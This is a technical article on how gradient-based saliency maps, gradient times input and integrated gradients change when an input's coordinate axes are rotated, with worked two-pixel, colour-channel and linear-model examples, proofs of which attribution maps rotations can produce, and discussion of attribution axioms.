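# How gradient-based saliency maps depend on the coordinate basis of the input

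## Saliency maps, gradients and coordinates

A saliency map is a tool for explaining the output of a machine-learning model. It scores each input feature, such as a pixel in a photograph, by how strongly the output responds to a small change in that feature. For images, the scores form a picture that is bright where the response is strong. The scores come from the model's gradient, which software stores as a list with one number for each coordinate axis of the input. Describing the same photographs along different axes changes this list, and therefore the saliency map, even though the model's output for each photograph stays the same. This makes it hard to tell how much of a saliency map comes from the model and how much from the axes.

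### The gradient and the map

A model, for this purpose, is a function f that takes n numbers, x₁ to xₙ, and returns a single score f(x). A greyscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 10,000 brightness values, and the score might be a network's score for the class "dog". (A classifier has one score per class, and an explanation deals with one of them at a time.)

The partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the score changes when feature i changes and every other feature stays where it is. If it equals 2 for some pixel, then brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.02. The gradient collects all n of these rates:

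∇f(x) = (∂f/∂x₁, ∂f/∂x₂, …, ∂f/∂xₙ)

The saliency map keeps their sizes and drops their signs:

(|∂f/∂x₁|, |∂f/∂x₂|, …, |∂f/∂xₙ|)

Both belong to one particular input x. Unless f is linear, a different photograph will generally have a different gradient.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) named the saliency map in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a class score, and they began with a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, where the size of each weight is an obvious measure of how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image it can be approximated by a linear function (the first-order Taylor expansion) whose weights are the partial derivatives of the score. The saliency map lists these weights. A colour pixel has three derivatives, for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues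 kept the one with the largest absolute value. A single backward pass through the network produces the whole map, so the method takes little computation. They credited Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique in 2010.

These maps carry information about the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of several networks with random ones. The gradient maps changed substantially, whereas maps from guided backpropagation, a method that alters the backward pass, stayed almost the same. Simonyan and colleagues also used their maps to locate objects in the ILSVRC-2013 image-recognition contest. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, but their network had learned only from image labels, not from object locations. The linear example assumes that pixels are the things to rank.

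The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists several other names for a saliency map, including "sensitivity map", "pixel attribution map" and "feature relevance". According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), pathology researchers use saliency maps to highlight nuclei or tumour regions in small patches of tissue images, but the maps are unstable and lack quantitative validation, so they are insufficient on their own for clinical reporting. The medical-imaging review *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* includes maps of the brain regions behind a classification by sex and maps of the optic disc in children with a swollen optic nerve. In some fields, a related method is more common. Of the 127 studies in *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, 31 used Grad-CAM, which applies gradients to a late layer of the network and gives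 a coarser picture, and only 3 used saliency maps. *GRAIL* (2026) notes that researchers often use gradient-based saliency on trained language models to find the tokens (words or pieces of words) that most influenced an output.

### Contributions and baselines

A derivative describes the effect of a small change in a feature, but people often want to know how much each feature contributed to the score the model gave. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrated the difference with a linear forecast of capital after ten years, 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts in two investments. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar earns far more in the second investment. But for someone who put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes more to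 the final capital, $105,000 compared with $10,000.

An attribution is a score for a feature's part in a model's output. The dollar amounts in this example are attributions of the kind known as gradient times input:

(gradient times input)ᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) reported that multiplying the gradient by the input substantially improves saliency maps, and interpreted the product as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that researchers who study the internals of language models later rediscovered the method and called it attribution patching. A language model represents each token by an embedding, a long list of numbers, and *ABLE* (2026) sums the products across each embedding to get one score per token.

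Both the gradient and its product with the input miss an input's contribution where the function has flattened out. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) gave the example of a function of one input that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so both give x no credit, even though the score would be 0 if x were 0.

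Their remedy compares the input with a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features, such as a black image. Integrated gradients (IG) averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input and multiplies it by the difference between them:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. Its average is ½, and 2 × ½ = 1 recovers the whole score. This is no accident. Integrated gradients have a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline:

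IG₁ + IG₂ + … + IGₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. By the chain rule, the n terms sum to the rate at which f changes along the line, and the integral of that rate is the total change in f.

In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations along the line approximate the integral to within 5%. A single evaluation at x, with a baseline of zero, gives gradient times input, which in general lacks completeness. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say it is complete only for linear models. This is slightly too strict. It is also complete for networks built from ReLU units, a common piecewise-linear component, if they contain no additive constants, because their output then grows in proportion to their input.

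IG's attributions can change with the baseline. For the function x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey show that IG gives (½, ½) with baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) with baseline (1, 0). Both are correct because each divides up the change in score from a different baseline. For language models, many implementations use an embedding of zeros as the baseline, but *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that a model never learned to treat zeros as missing information. It instead uses a mask token, which the model learned in training to treat as "nothing known at this position".

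### Arrows and their coordinates

Users of integrated gradients have to choose a baseline. The coordinate axes are also a choice, but people usually keep the ones the data are stored in without considering others.

A vector, in the geometric sense, is an arrow with a length and a direction. To describe it with a list of coordinates, we need to choose axes. For example, someone who walks in a straight line to a point 3 km east and 4 km north of where they started has covered 5 km. With axes pointing east and north, their displacement is (3, 4). With one axis along their path and the other perpendicular to it, the same displacement is (5, 0).

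An orthonormal basis is a set of n directions b₁, …, bₙ, each of length one and each perpendicular to all the others. Every input is a combination of these directions in exactly one way, and its coordinate along bᵢ is the dot product of bᵢ with x (multiply matching entries and add up the results). Pixels already supply such a basis, in which each direction brightens one pixel and leaves the rest alone. To move to another, write the new directions in the old coordinates and make them the rows of a matrix Q. Then

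z = Qx

converts any input from the old list to the new one. A matrix of this kind is orthogonal, which means that QᵀQ is the identity matrix. Its transpose Qᵀ (Q with rows and columns exchanged) undoes it, so x = Qᵀz, and the new list holds exactly the same information as the old. Lengths and angles also come out the same in both. An orthogonal matrix may include a reflection, and "a rotation of the features" is shorthand for either case.

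Requiring every basis vector to have length one excludes changes of units, which can also alter a saliency map. Recording brightness from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides every derivative by 255, and rescaling only some of the features can change their ranking in the map. Switching between orthonormal bases involves no rescaling, so any change in the map comes from the directions of the axes.

### One image, two descriptions

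Take an image with only two pixels, left and right. The usual description is the list (left, right). Another is (sum, difference), with each divided by √2:

s = (left + right)/√2, d = (left − right)/√2

The sum measures overall brightness, and the difference measures contrast, acting as a very small edge detector. Dividing by √2 gives both new directions length one, so the rows of Q are (1/√2, 1/√2) and (1/√2, −1/√2). This Q includes a reflection, but reversing the sign of d would make it a pure rotation of the axes by 45 degrees. The image with left = 3 and right = 1 becomes s ≈ 2.83 and d ≈ 1.41, and its squared length is 10 in both coordinate systems.

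Nobody has to retrain the model to use the new description. One converts (s, d) back to pixels and runs the model as before, which amounts to a new function

g(s, d) = f((s + d)/√2, (s − d)/√2)

By construction, g and f give every image the same score. Let the model be f = 2 × left. Substitution gives g = √2·s + √2·d, and both equal 6 for the example image. The saliency map over the pixels is (2, 0), so only the left pixel is salient. The map over sum and difference is (1.41, 1.41), so the two features are equally salient. The table adds two other models, and all maps are computed at the image (3, 1).

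| Model | Score in both descriptions | Map over (left, right) | Map over (sum, difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × left | 6 | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| left + right | 4 | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| left × right | 3 | (1, 3) | (2.83, 1.41) |

For left + right, the pixel map gives both pixels equal saliency, while the map in sum and difference coordinates gives all the saliency to the sum. For the product model, which is nonlinear, the pixel map gives the right pixel three times the saliency of the left, and the other map gives the sum twice the saliency of the difference.

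Every entry in these maps is a correct derivative, and the two columns do not contradict each other because the sum is a different quantity from the left pixel. The choice of features determines whether the model 2 × left depends on one feature or equally on two. People can miss this when they read a map. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), for example, describes a pixel with a large derivative as one the network is "looking at", which sounds like a fact about the network alone.

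This dependence on coordinates is consistent with implementation invariance, the axiom from Sundararajan and colleagues that two networks which compute the same function must receive the same attributions. Gradients satisfy the axiom, but it only compares networks that take the same list of inputs, and f and g take different lists. A closely related problem occurs in genetics. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) scores genetic variants through an embedding that the network learns, so two networks with identical outputs but different embeddings can produce different attributions. The paper lists this as a limitation.

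Current reporting standards do not cover the choice of axes. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies that includes stating what counts as a feature, such as pixels, tokens or graph nodes, but no item mentions the coordinate basis. The omission probably does little harm for photographs, since every reader assumes pixels. Readers have no such default for word embeddings, whose hundreds or thousands of coordinates have no names and no obvious meaning individually.

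## What a rotation changes in a gradient map

Describing a two-pixel image by the sum and difference of its pixel values, instead of by the left and right values, changed the saliency map although the model stayed the same. The same calculation works for any differentiable model with any number of inputs, and it shows what depends on the choice of axes. But researchers use "rotation" for several operations, and the calculation applies to only one of them.

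### Three operations called rotation

A rotation Q of the features changes the photograph's coordinates from x to z = Qx, but not the photograph itself. The function g(z) = f(Qᵀz) then replaces f(x).

Other researchers turn the photograph itself and feed it to the unchanged model. The turned photograph is a different input, so the model may score it differently. Turning a photograph is also a much narrower operation than rotating the features. A 90-degree turn of a square picture only moves brightness values to other places in the list, whereas a rotation of the features can mix pixels into sums and differences.

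Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, studied models whose output should stay the same when the input is transformed. For example, a heartbeat recording shifted in time still shows the same heartbeat, so if the model scores both versions alike, the saliency map should shift with the signal. They proved that plain gradients transform with the input whenever the transformation is orthogonal and leaves the model's output exactly unchanged. This can fail when the output is only approximately unchanged. In one image network, rotating or reflecting the image barely changed the output throughout training, but the gradients stopped rotating and reflecting with the image.

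If an image classifier relies on different parts of an object after a flip, that is a property of the model, and more training can reduce it. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, trained classifiers to rely on the same parts before and after a flip. On one vision transformer, their measure of attribution stability rose from 0.14 to 0.27, and accuracy fell by 0.28 percentage points. Training cannot remove the effect of rotating the features, because the map changes even though g equals f by construction.

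One can also rotate the data and train a new model on them. The new model may compute a different function, so changes in its maps may come from the new axes, the retraining, or both. From here on, the model is fixed and only the axes rotate.

### The transformation rule

Since x = Qᵀz, each old coordinate is a weighted sum of the new ones:

xⱼ = Q₁ⱼz₁ + Q₂ⱼz₂ + … + Qₙⱼzₙ

Raising zᵢ by a small amount therefore raises xⱼ by Qᵢⱼ times that amount. The chain rule adds up the effects on the score through all the old coordinates:

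∂g/∂zᵢ = Qᵢ₁ ∂f/∂x₁ + Qᵢ₂ ∂f/∂x₂ + … + Qᵢₙ ∂f/∂xₙ

For the whole list at once, this is

∇g(z) = Q ∇f(x)

Row i of Q is the new axis bᵢ, so the new derivative is the dot product bᵢ · ∇f(x). This is a directional derivative, the rate at which the score changes as the input moves in a given direction. In *Principal Sensitivity Analysis*, Koyamada, Koyama and colleagues (2014) used the same formula to extend sensitivity from single features to arbitrary directions. A partial derivative is the special case where the direction is one of the axes.

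The matrix that converts the input also converts the gradient. The gradient is therefore equivariant, which means that it changes in step with the basis and its new coordinates describe the same arrow as the old ones. Song, Song and Ermon (2018), in *Accelerating Natural Gradient with Higher-Order Invariance*, make the general point that geometric objects exist independently of coordinates, while the numbers that represent them do not. (The simple form of the rule requires an orthogonal Q. The proof by Crabbé and van der Schaar covers any invertible matrix and multiplies the gradient by the inverse of its transpose, which for an orthogonal matrix is the matrix itself. Stretching an axis would make the two differ.)

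Software can compute the gradient without the formula by differentiating through the conversion from z back to x. Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025) compute saliency maps this way in *One Wave To Explain Them All*. They use wavelet coefficients in place of z. These coefficients describe an image by its patterns at different scales. They say that earlier work on attribution overlooked the choice of domain.

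Moving the origin, unlike rotating the axes, does not change the gradient. If z = x + c for a constant c, a small step in z is the same small step in x, so every derivative stays the same. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two handwritten-digit networks with identical outputs, one for brightness values from 0 to 1 and one for values from −1 to 0, and their gradient maps are the same.

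A saliency map departs from the transformation rule at its last step, when it drops the signs. Let L be the length of the gradient and θᵢ the angle between the gradient and the new axis bᵢ. Then the saliency of feature i is

|∂g/∂zᵢ| = L |cos θᵢ|

The length and the gradient's direction belong to the function at that input. The angles also depend on where the axes point.

### The example 3x₁ + 4x₂

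Take the linear model f = 3x₁ + 4x₂. Its gradient is (3, 4) at every input, and so is its saliency map. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives the coordinates

z₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, z₂ = (x₂ − x₁)/√2

The new derivatives are (3 + 4)/√2 ≈ 4.95 and (4 − 3)/√2 ≈ 0.71. The second feature had the larger score before the rotation, but now the first feature's score is seven times the second's.

Other angles give other maps:

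| Axes turned by | Saliency map | Squared scores | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (3, 4) | (9, 16) | 25 |
| 8.1° | (3.54, 3.54) | (12.5, 12.5) | 25 |
| 45° | (4.95, 0.71) | (24.5, 0.5) | 25 |
| 53.1° | (5, 0) | (25, 0) | 25 |
| 90° | (4, 3) | (16, 9) | 25 |

Rotating the axes by 53.1 degrees aligns the first axis with the gradient, so that axis has all the saliency. Rotating them by 90 degrees swaps the two axes, apart from a sign, and the scores swap too.

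A saliency map alone is not enough to calculate the map in other axes, because it omits the signs of the gradient. The models 3x₁ + 4x₂ and 3x₁ − 4x₂ both have the map (3, 4), but in axes turned by 45 degrees their maps are (4.95, 0.71) and (0.71, 4.95), respectively. A researcher who may later want another basis should therefore save the signed gradient.

Comparisons between maps also depend on the basis. These two models look identical in their pixel maps but seem to rely on almost opposite features when the maps are computed in the rotated axes.

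### Which maps are possible

The sum of squares in the table stays at 25 because an orthogonal matrix preserves lengths. For a single gradient, this is the only restriction. If non-negative numbers p₁, …, pₙ add up to L², the squared length of the gradient, then some rotation of the features makes them the squared scores.

To prove it, write v for the gradient and let t be the arrow with components √p₁, …, √pₙ. Both arrows have length L. If they coincide, no rotation is necessary. Otherwise, place a mirror through the origin, perpendicular to v − t. Because v and t are equally long, the mirror lies exactly halfway between them and reflects v onto t. The matrix of this reflection is

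Q = I − 2uuᵀ, with u = (v − t)/‖v − t‖

where I is the identity matrix and ‖ ‖ stands for length. In the new coordinates the gradient is Qv = t, and its squared components are the chosen numbers. Anyone who prefers a rotation without a reflection can reverse one of the new axes, which changes a sign and leaves every square alone.

Setting v = (3, 4) and t = (5, 0) moves all the example's saliency onto one feature. Then u = (−1, 2)/√5, and the rows of Q are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The first new derivative is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and the second is 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0.

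The same construction works for a photograph with 10,000 pixels. In one basis, a single feature has saliency L and the rest have zero, while in another, each of the 10,000 features has saliency L/100. The same gradient can therefore produce a map with a few bright spots or a map of uniform grey, so the number of salient features and their ranking depend on the basis as well as the function.

Choosing the axes from a gradient gives a basis specific to one model, one class and, unless the model is linear, one input. Rotations also preserve the angles between gradients, so if the gradients for two photographs are perpendicular, no single rotation can make both put all their weight on the same feature.

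Averaging squared gradients over many inputs can remove the map's dependence on rotation. Koyamada and colleagues describe a sensitivity map that averages the squared derivative of each feature over a dataset. For the product model left × right from the two-pixel example, the gradient is (0, 1) at the image (1, 0) and (1, 0) at the image (0, 1). If the axes turn by an angle θ, the squared scores are sin²θ and cos²θ at the first image and cos²θ and sin²θ at the second. Over a dataset of these two images, both features average ½ at every angle, even though a rotation can divide either image's total score between the features in any proportion. Most datasets fall between this case and that of a linear model, where averaging changes nothing because the gradient is the same everywhere.

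If each new axis is one of the old axes, possibly reversed, the map keeps its values for every gradient, though their order may change. No other rotation has this property. A gradient along a single old axis gives a map with one nonzero entry, and any other rotation would spread at least one such gradient over several features.

### What stays the same in every basis

A quantity is invariant if it has the same value in every basis considered. The length of the gradient is invariant under rotations of the features. It is the fastest rate at which the score can rise per unit of movement in the input. For the score 3x₁ + 4x₂, this rate is 5 in every rotated basis.

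Other single-number summaries of a map lack this property. The sum of the saliencies is 7 in the original axes of the example, 5.66 after a turn of 45 degrees and 5 after a turn of 53.1 degrees. With n features, the sum can lie anywhere between L and √n × L, so for 10,000 pixels the largest possible sum is 100 times the smallest.

The derivative along a named direction also survives. "Named" means that the direction stands for a particular change to the input, such as brightening the left pixel, and does not just mean "the first coordinate". If v is the direction in the old coordinates, it becomes Qv in the new ones, and

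(Qv) · (Q∇f) = v · ∇f

because orthogonal matrices preserve dot products. Brightening the left pixel, for instance, is the direction (1, 0) in pixel coordinates and (1/√2, 1/√2) in sum and difference. The model 2 × left has the derivatives √2 and √2 in the second description, and the dot product is 1 + 1 = 2, exactly the derivative in the pixel map.

So a rotation loses no information about the pixels. Someone who works in sum and difference coordinates can still calculate how strongly the score responds to the left pixel and will get the same value as before the rotation.

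By the same argument, a rotation does not change the angle between the gradients of two models, or of one model at two inputs. The models 3x₁ + 4x₂ and 3x₁ − 4x₂ have saliency maps that agree perfectly in one basis and hardly at all in another, but their gradients are about 106 degrees apart in both.

Some information about location also survives if the rotation mixes features only within separate groups. Each group's part of the gradient then rotates separately, so the sum of its squared derivatives stays the same. In a language model, the coordinates of one token's embedding can form a group, and the length of the gradient over that group gives the token a score that is the same for any rotation within the embedding. A rotation that mixes features from different groups, such as taking the sum and difference of two pixels that are each their own group, can move squared saliency from one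 group to another.

### Colour channels

Only some of the usual rules for combining the derivatives with respect to a pixel's red, green and blue values into one score depend on the colour axes. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value, while the plain-gradient baseline in *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) adds up the absolute values. Another option is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squares, which is the length of the pixel's part of the gradient.

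A hue change is a natural rotation to try. *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2023) describes it as a rotation of colour space about the line of greys, where red, green and blue are equal. In that paper, the rotation changes the image itself and gives some pixels impossible colours, such as a negative amount of blue, which the method then has to correct. Changing only the colour axes avoids this problem, because the software converts every pixel back to its original red, green and blue values before running the model.

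Turn the colour axes by 60 degrees about the line of greys. The new axes are

(2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3

and point roughly towards magenta, yellow and cyan. Now consider two pixels. At pixel A, the derivatives for red, green and blue are (3, 0, 0), and at pixel B they are (2, 2, −1). In the new axes, A's derivatives become (2, 2, −1) and B's become (0, 3, 0).

| Rule for combining channels | A and B in red, green, blue | A and B in the turned axes |
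|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute value | 3 and 2 | 2 and 3 |
| Sum of absolute values | 3 and 5 | 5 and 3 |
| Euclidean norm | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |

The largest-value rule makes pixel A brighter than pixel B in one map and darker in the other. The sum of absolute values also reverses their order, but in the opposite direction. The norm gives both pixels a score of 3 in both maps. The rotation can't change these scores because it never mixes one pixel with another.

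The problem disappears for all three rules when the turn is 120 degrees, because red, green and blue then trade places and each pixel keeps the same three absolute values. This angle also matters in network design. *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (2024) points out that an earlier method of building hue rotations into a network's colour filters gives valid filters only for multiples of 120 degrees and is approximate for finer steps.

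If a pixel's gradient has length L, its largest absolute component lies between L/√3 and L in any colour basis, and the sum of its absolute components lies between L and √3 × L. A rotation of the colour axes can therefore reverse the order of two pixels only if neither gradient is more than √3 ≈ 1.73 times as long as the other. This largely preserves the broad shape of a colour saliency map, but pixels with similar gradient lengths can change rank.

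Toolboxes have default ways of combining the colour channels into one value. According to Xplique's *API*, this explanation library takes the largest channel for saliency maps, as in the original paper, but the mean of the channels for most other gradient methods. For a signed gradient, the mean is one third of the rate at which the score changes when red, green and blue all rise together. A hue rotation doesn't change the mean because it keeps the line of greys in place, so both pixels in the example have a mean of 1 before and after. Colour rotations that move the line of greys do change the mean. Taking the mean can also hide a pixel, because derivatives of (3, −3, 0) average to zero even though their norm is 4.24.

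*There and Back Again* (2020) compares several ways to combine the channels inside a network, including the norm. One version of its method, NormGrad, multiplies the norm of the gradient by the norm of the layer's activations at each location. Rotating the channels among themselves changes neither norm. A variant that makes the maps more specific to a class multiplies gradient and activation channel by channel, discards the negative products and then takes the norm. Its scores depend on the channel axes because the multiplying and discarding act on each channel separately.

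## Gradient times input and integrated gradients under rotation

Saliency maps use only the gradient. Gradient times input and integrated gradients (IG) also use a second vector, the difference between the input and a baseline. Each feature's score is the product of that feature's coordinates in the two vectors. Rotating the axes changes both coordinates, and usually their product too.

### The score of a direction

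Gradient times input and integrated gradients (IG) both give feature i the score aᵢdᵢ, where d = x − x′ is the input minus the baseline. For gradient times input, the baseline is zero, so d is the input itself, and a is the gradient at the input. For IG, a is the average gradient along the line from the baseline to the input.

A rotation of the features converts the baseline as well as the input, so the difference becomes Qx − Qx′ = Qd. The straight line between the two points still passes through the same images. At each of them the gradient turns with the axes, so a becomes Qa. The feature along a new axis u therefore gets the score

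(u · d)(u · a)

This expression does not contain the other axes, so u gets the same score in every orthonormal basis that includes it.

The feature scores in any orthonormal basis add up to (Qd) · (Qa), which equals a · d because orthogonal matrices preserve dot products. The choice of basis therefore affects only how this total is divided among the features. For IG, completeness makes the total equal to the change in the model's output between baseline and input.

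For the model left × right from the two-pixel example, with the image (3, 1) and a black baseline, the gradient at the point (3α, α) on the line from the baseline to the image is (α, 3α), so its average along the line is (0.5, 1.5). IG gives each pixel 1.5, and the total of 3 is the model's output. In sum and difference coordinates, the image is (2.83, 1.41) and the average gradient is (1.41, −0.71), so IG gives the sum 4 and the difference −1. These scores equal the model's two terms in these coordinates, half the square of the sum and minus half the square of the difference. Gradient times input doubles all of these scores, so its total is 6, twice the output, in both coordinate systems.

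The formula extends to groups of directions. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) rotated the activations of a hidden layer in image networks (the numbers it passes to the next layer) and then rotated them back, which leaves the output unchanged. Between the two rotations, they scored subspaces, each containing one or more of the new axes. For gradient times input, and for IG with a zero baseline, a subspace's score is the dot product of the parts of a and d that lie in it. Rotating the axes within a subspace does not change its score, and the subspace scores add up to the original total.

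### How far a rotation can move the credit

Suppose that a = (3, 4) and d = (2, 1). The linear model 3x₁ + 4x₂ produces these arrows at the input (2, 1) with a zero baseline. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so IG and gradient times input agree, and the scores are 3 × 2 = 6 and 4 × 1 = 4. Turning the axes changes them as follows:

| Axes turned by | a | d | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
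| 0° | (3, 4) | (2, 1) | (6, 4) | 10 |
| 26.6° | (4.47, 2.24) | (2.24, 0) | (10, 0) | 10 |
| 39.8° | (4.87, 1.15) | (2.18, −0.51) | (10.59, −0.59) | 10 |
| 45° | (4.95, 0.71) | (2.12, −0.71) | (10.5, −0.5) | 10 |
| 53.1° | (5, 0) | (2, −1) | (10, 0) | 10 |
| 90° | (4, −3) | (1, −2) | (4, 6) | 10 |

The first axis gets the whole total at two angles. It points along d at 26.6 degrees and along a at 53.1 degrees. In each case, that vector's coordinate on the second axis is zero, so the second axis gets a score of zero. Halfway between these angles, the first axis gets more than the total, and the second axis gets a negative score that offsets the excess.

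If x₁ and x₂ were the coordinates of a two-dimensional token embedding, the sum of the products would give the token a score of 10 at every rotation angle. The Euclidean norm of the products, which some people might prefer as a score, rises from 7.2 to 10.5 when the axes turn by 45 degrees.

To find the extremes for any a and d, write the score as

uᵀMu, with M = (adᵀ + daᵀ)/2

Here adᵀ is the matrix with aᵢdⱼ in row i and column j. Averaging it with its transpose makes M symmetric and leaves the score alone. Over all directions u of length one, the largest and smallest values of uᵀMu are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of M. (An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and the eigenvalue is the factor.)

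M sends every direction perpendicular to both a and d to zero. In the plane of a and d, one eigenvector bisects the angle between the two arrows and the other is perpendicular to it. Multiplying M by a/‖a‖ + d/‖d‖, which points along the bisector, and then by a/‖a‖ − d/‖d‖ gives the eigenvalues

λ₊ = (a · d + ‖a‖‖d‖)/2 and λ₋ = (a · d − ‖a‖‖d‖)/2

In the example, ‖a‖‖d‖ = 5 × √5 ≈ 11.18, so no direction can score more than 10.59 or less than −0.59.

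The scores in a basis are the diagonal entries of QMQᵀ, and the Schur–Horn theorem describes all the diagonals that rotations can produce. A list of n numbers is possible exactly when it adds up to the same total as the eigenvalues and, for every k, its k largest entries add up to no more than the k largest eigenvalues do. Since the eigenvalues of M other than λ₊ and λ₋ are all zero, a division of the credit is possible exactly when the scores add up to a · d and the positive scores alone add up to at most λ₊.

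For example, if a third feature is zero in both vectors, one rotation gives the scores (5, 3, 2) and another gives (10.5, −0.2, −0.3). No rotation gives (6, 5, −1), because the positive scores would sum to 11, which exceeds the limit of 10.59.

If the total is positive, any way of dividing it into non-negative parts passes the test. The squared saliency scores from the previous section are the special case in which d equals a, where λ₋ is zero, so no score can be negative. Chormai and colleagues prove that scores for subspaces also cannot be negative when the two vectors point in the same direction.

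The largest changes relative to the total occur when the vectors a and d are perpendicular. The model 3x₂ at the input (2, 0) has a = (0, 3) and d = (2, 0). Both features score zero, because x₁ has no effect and x₂ is at its baseline, so the map is blank. After a 45-degree rotation the scores are 3 and −3, and a reader would see strong positive and negative evidence.

Expected Gradients is one of the methods that average IG over many baselines, and Sarpong and Commey list it as keeping IG's axioms. Its scores follow the same formula, with M averaged over the baselines. The averaged matrix can have more than two nonzero eigenvalues, so the Schur–Horn test may rule out more divisions, including the one that gives everything to a single feature.

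### Why other methods cannot avoid this

Three common axioms are enough to determine these scores for a linear model. Linearity requires the attributions of a weighted sum of models to be the same weighted sum of the models' attributions. The dummy axiom assigns zero attribution to a feature that never affects the output. Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions across features.

The model 3x₁ + 4x₂ is the sum of 3x₁ and 4x₂. By the dummy axiom, x₂ gets no attribution for 3x₁, so completeness assigns all of it to x₁. The same reasoning assigns 4x₂ to x₂, and by linearity the attributions for the two terms add. At the input (2, 1) with a zero baseline, the attribution must therefore be (6, 4). Butler, Feng and Djurić (2024), in *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes*, call this the canonical attribution for a linear model.

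A linear model stays linear in the rotated axes, where the same argument gives (10.5, −0.5). Any method that satisfies the three axioms in both bases must therefore change its scores when the axes rotate. This includes Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over the orders in which features can switch from baseline to input, so the change is not caused by integrating along a line.

### Units and the origin

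Some changes of coordinates leave IG scores unchanged. Suppose a model's output rises by 0.5 for each degree Celsius. At 20 °C, with a baseline of 0 °C, IG gives temperature a score of 0.5 × 20 = 10. In Fahrenheit, the derivative is 0.278 and the temperature rises from 32 to 68 degrees, so the score is 0.278 × 36 = 10 again. Changing the unit multiplies the difference from the baseline by some factor and divides the derivative by the same factor.

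Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) list this property, affine scale invariance, as a desirable axiom in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Multiplying a feature by a nonzero constant and adding another constant must not change the scores, provided that the baseline and the model are converted too. The methods come from economics, where they divide a shared cost among the people who caused it, and Friedman's *Paths in Additive Cost Sharing* had already described which methods don't depend on units.

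Butler and colleagues demonstrated the property with a six-feature model of house prices in New Taipei City. They computed IG for one house with and without normalising the data, and the attributions were identical even though the input values looked quite different. They caution that normalisation can still affect what a model learns.

Among linear changes of coordinates, only rescaling the features one at a time (including reversing their signs) preserves every feature's score for every model. When a change mixes features, each new difference can combine several old differences, and each new derivative can combine several old derivatives, so the factors no longer cancel feature by feature. Standardising each column of a dataset therefore preserves IG scores, but converting the columns to principal components, which are weighted sums of all the columns, can change them.

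Gradient times input stays the same when the input is rescaled, but changes when its zero point moves. In the temperature example, it is 10 in Celsius and 0.278 × 68 ≈ 18.9 in Fahrenheit. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, published in 2017, made this problem well known. It compares two digit-recognition networks that differ only in the constants of the first layer, which the researchers adjusted to cancel a uniform shift in input brightness. The networks have the same plain gradients, but gradient times input produced different maps for them, as did IG with an all-zero baseline. IG produced the same map for both when the baseline was a black image, set to the lowest pixel value in the data, because the brightness shift changed that value by the same amount as every other pixel value.

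*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* then shifted the data by a checkerboard pattern instead of a uniform amount. The black baseline failed too, and the checkerboard appeared in the attribution maps. The paper also used a hand-drawn cat to design a shift that would produce a misleading map for a chosen digit. Such a shift is easy to construct for gradient times input, because adding sᵢ/aᵢ − xᵢ to pixel i gives that pixel any desired score sᵢ wherever the derivative aᵢ is not zero. Averaging the maps over noisy copies of the input did not remove the problem.

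Adding the checkerboard to the baseline as well as to the data fixes these failures for IG, because d and therefore every score stay the same. Adjusting the baseline does not help with rotation. Rotation leaves a zero baseline at zero and converts any other baseline correctly, but the scores still change.

### An argument from coordinate transformations

*Interpretability*, a 2024 blog post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that good behaviour under a change of basis singles out IG. The researchers wanted to attribute the activations in one layer of a network to those in an earlier layer. They wrote that hidden layers have no obvious preferred basis, so any structure that matters for the computation should be independent of the coordinates.

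They add "Consistency under Coordinate Transformations" to the axioms of implementation invariance, completeness, linearity and dummy, which they call sensitivity. In an orthonormal basis whose first axis points along the activation vector, measured from the baseline, the first component must receive the full attribution. The other components must receive none, because they are all zero and so cannot have influenced the output.

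Integrated gradients (IG) passes because, when u points along d, the score (u · d)(u · a) equals a · d, and every axis perpendicular to d scores zero. It is harder to show that nothing else passes.

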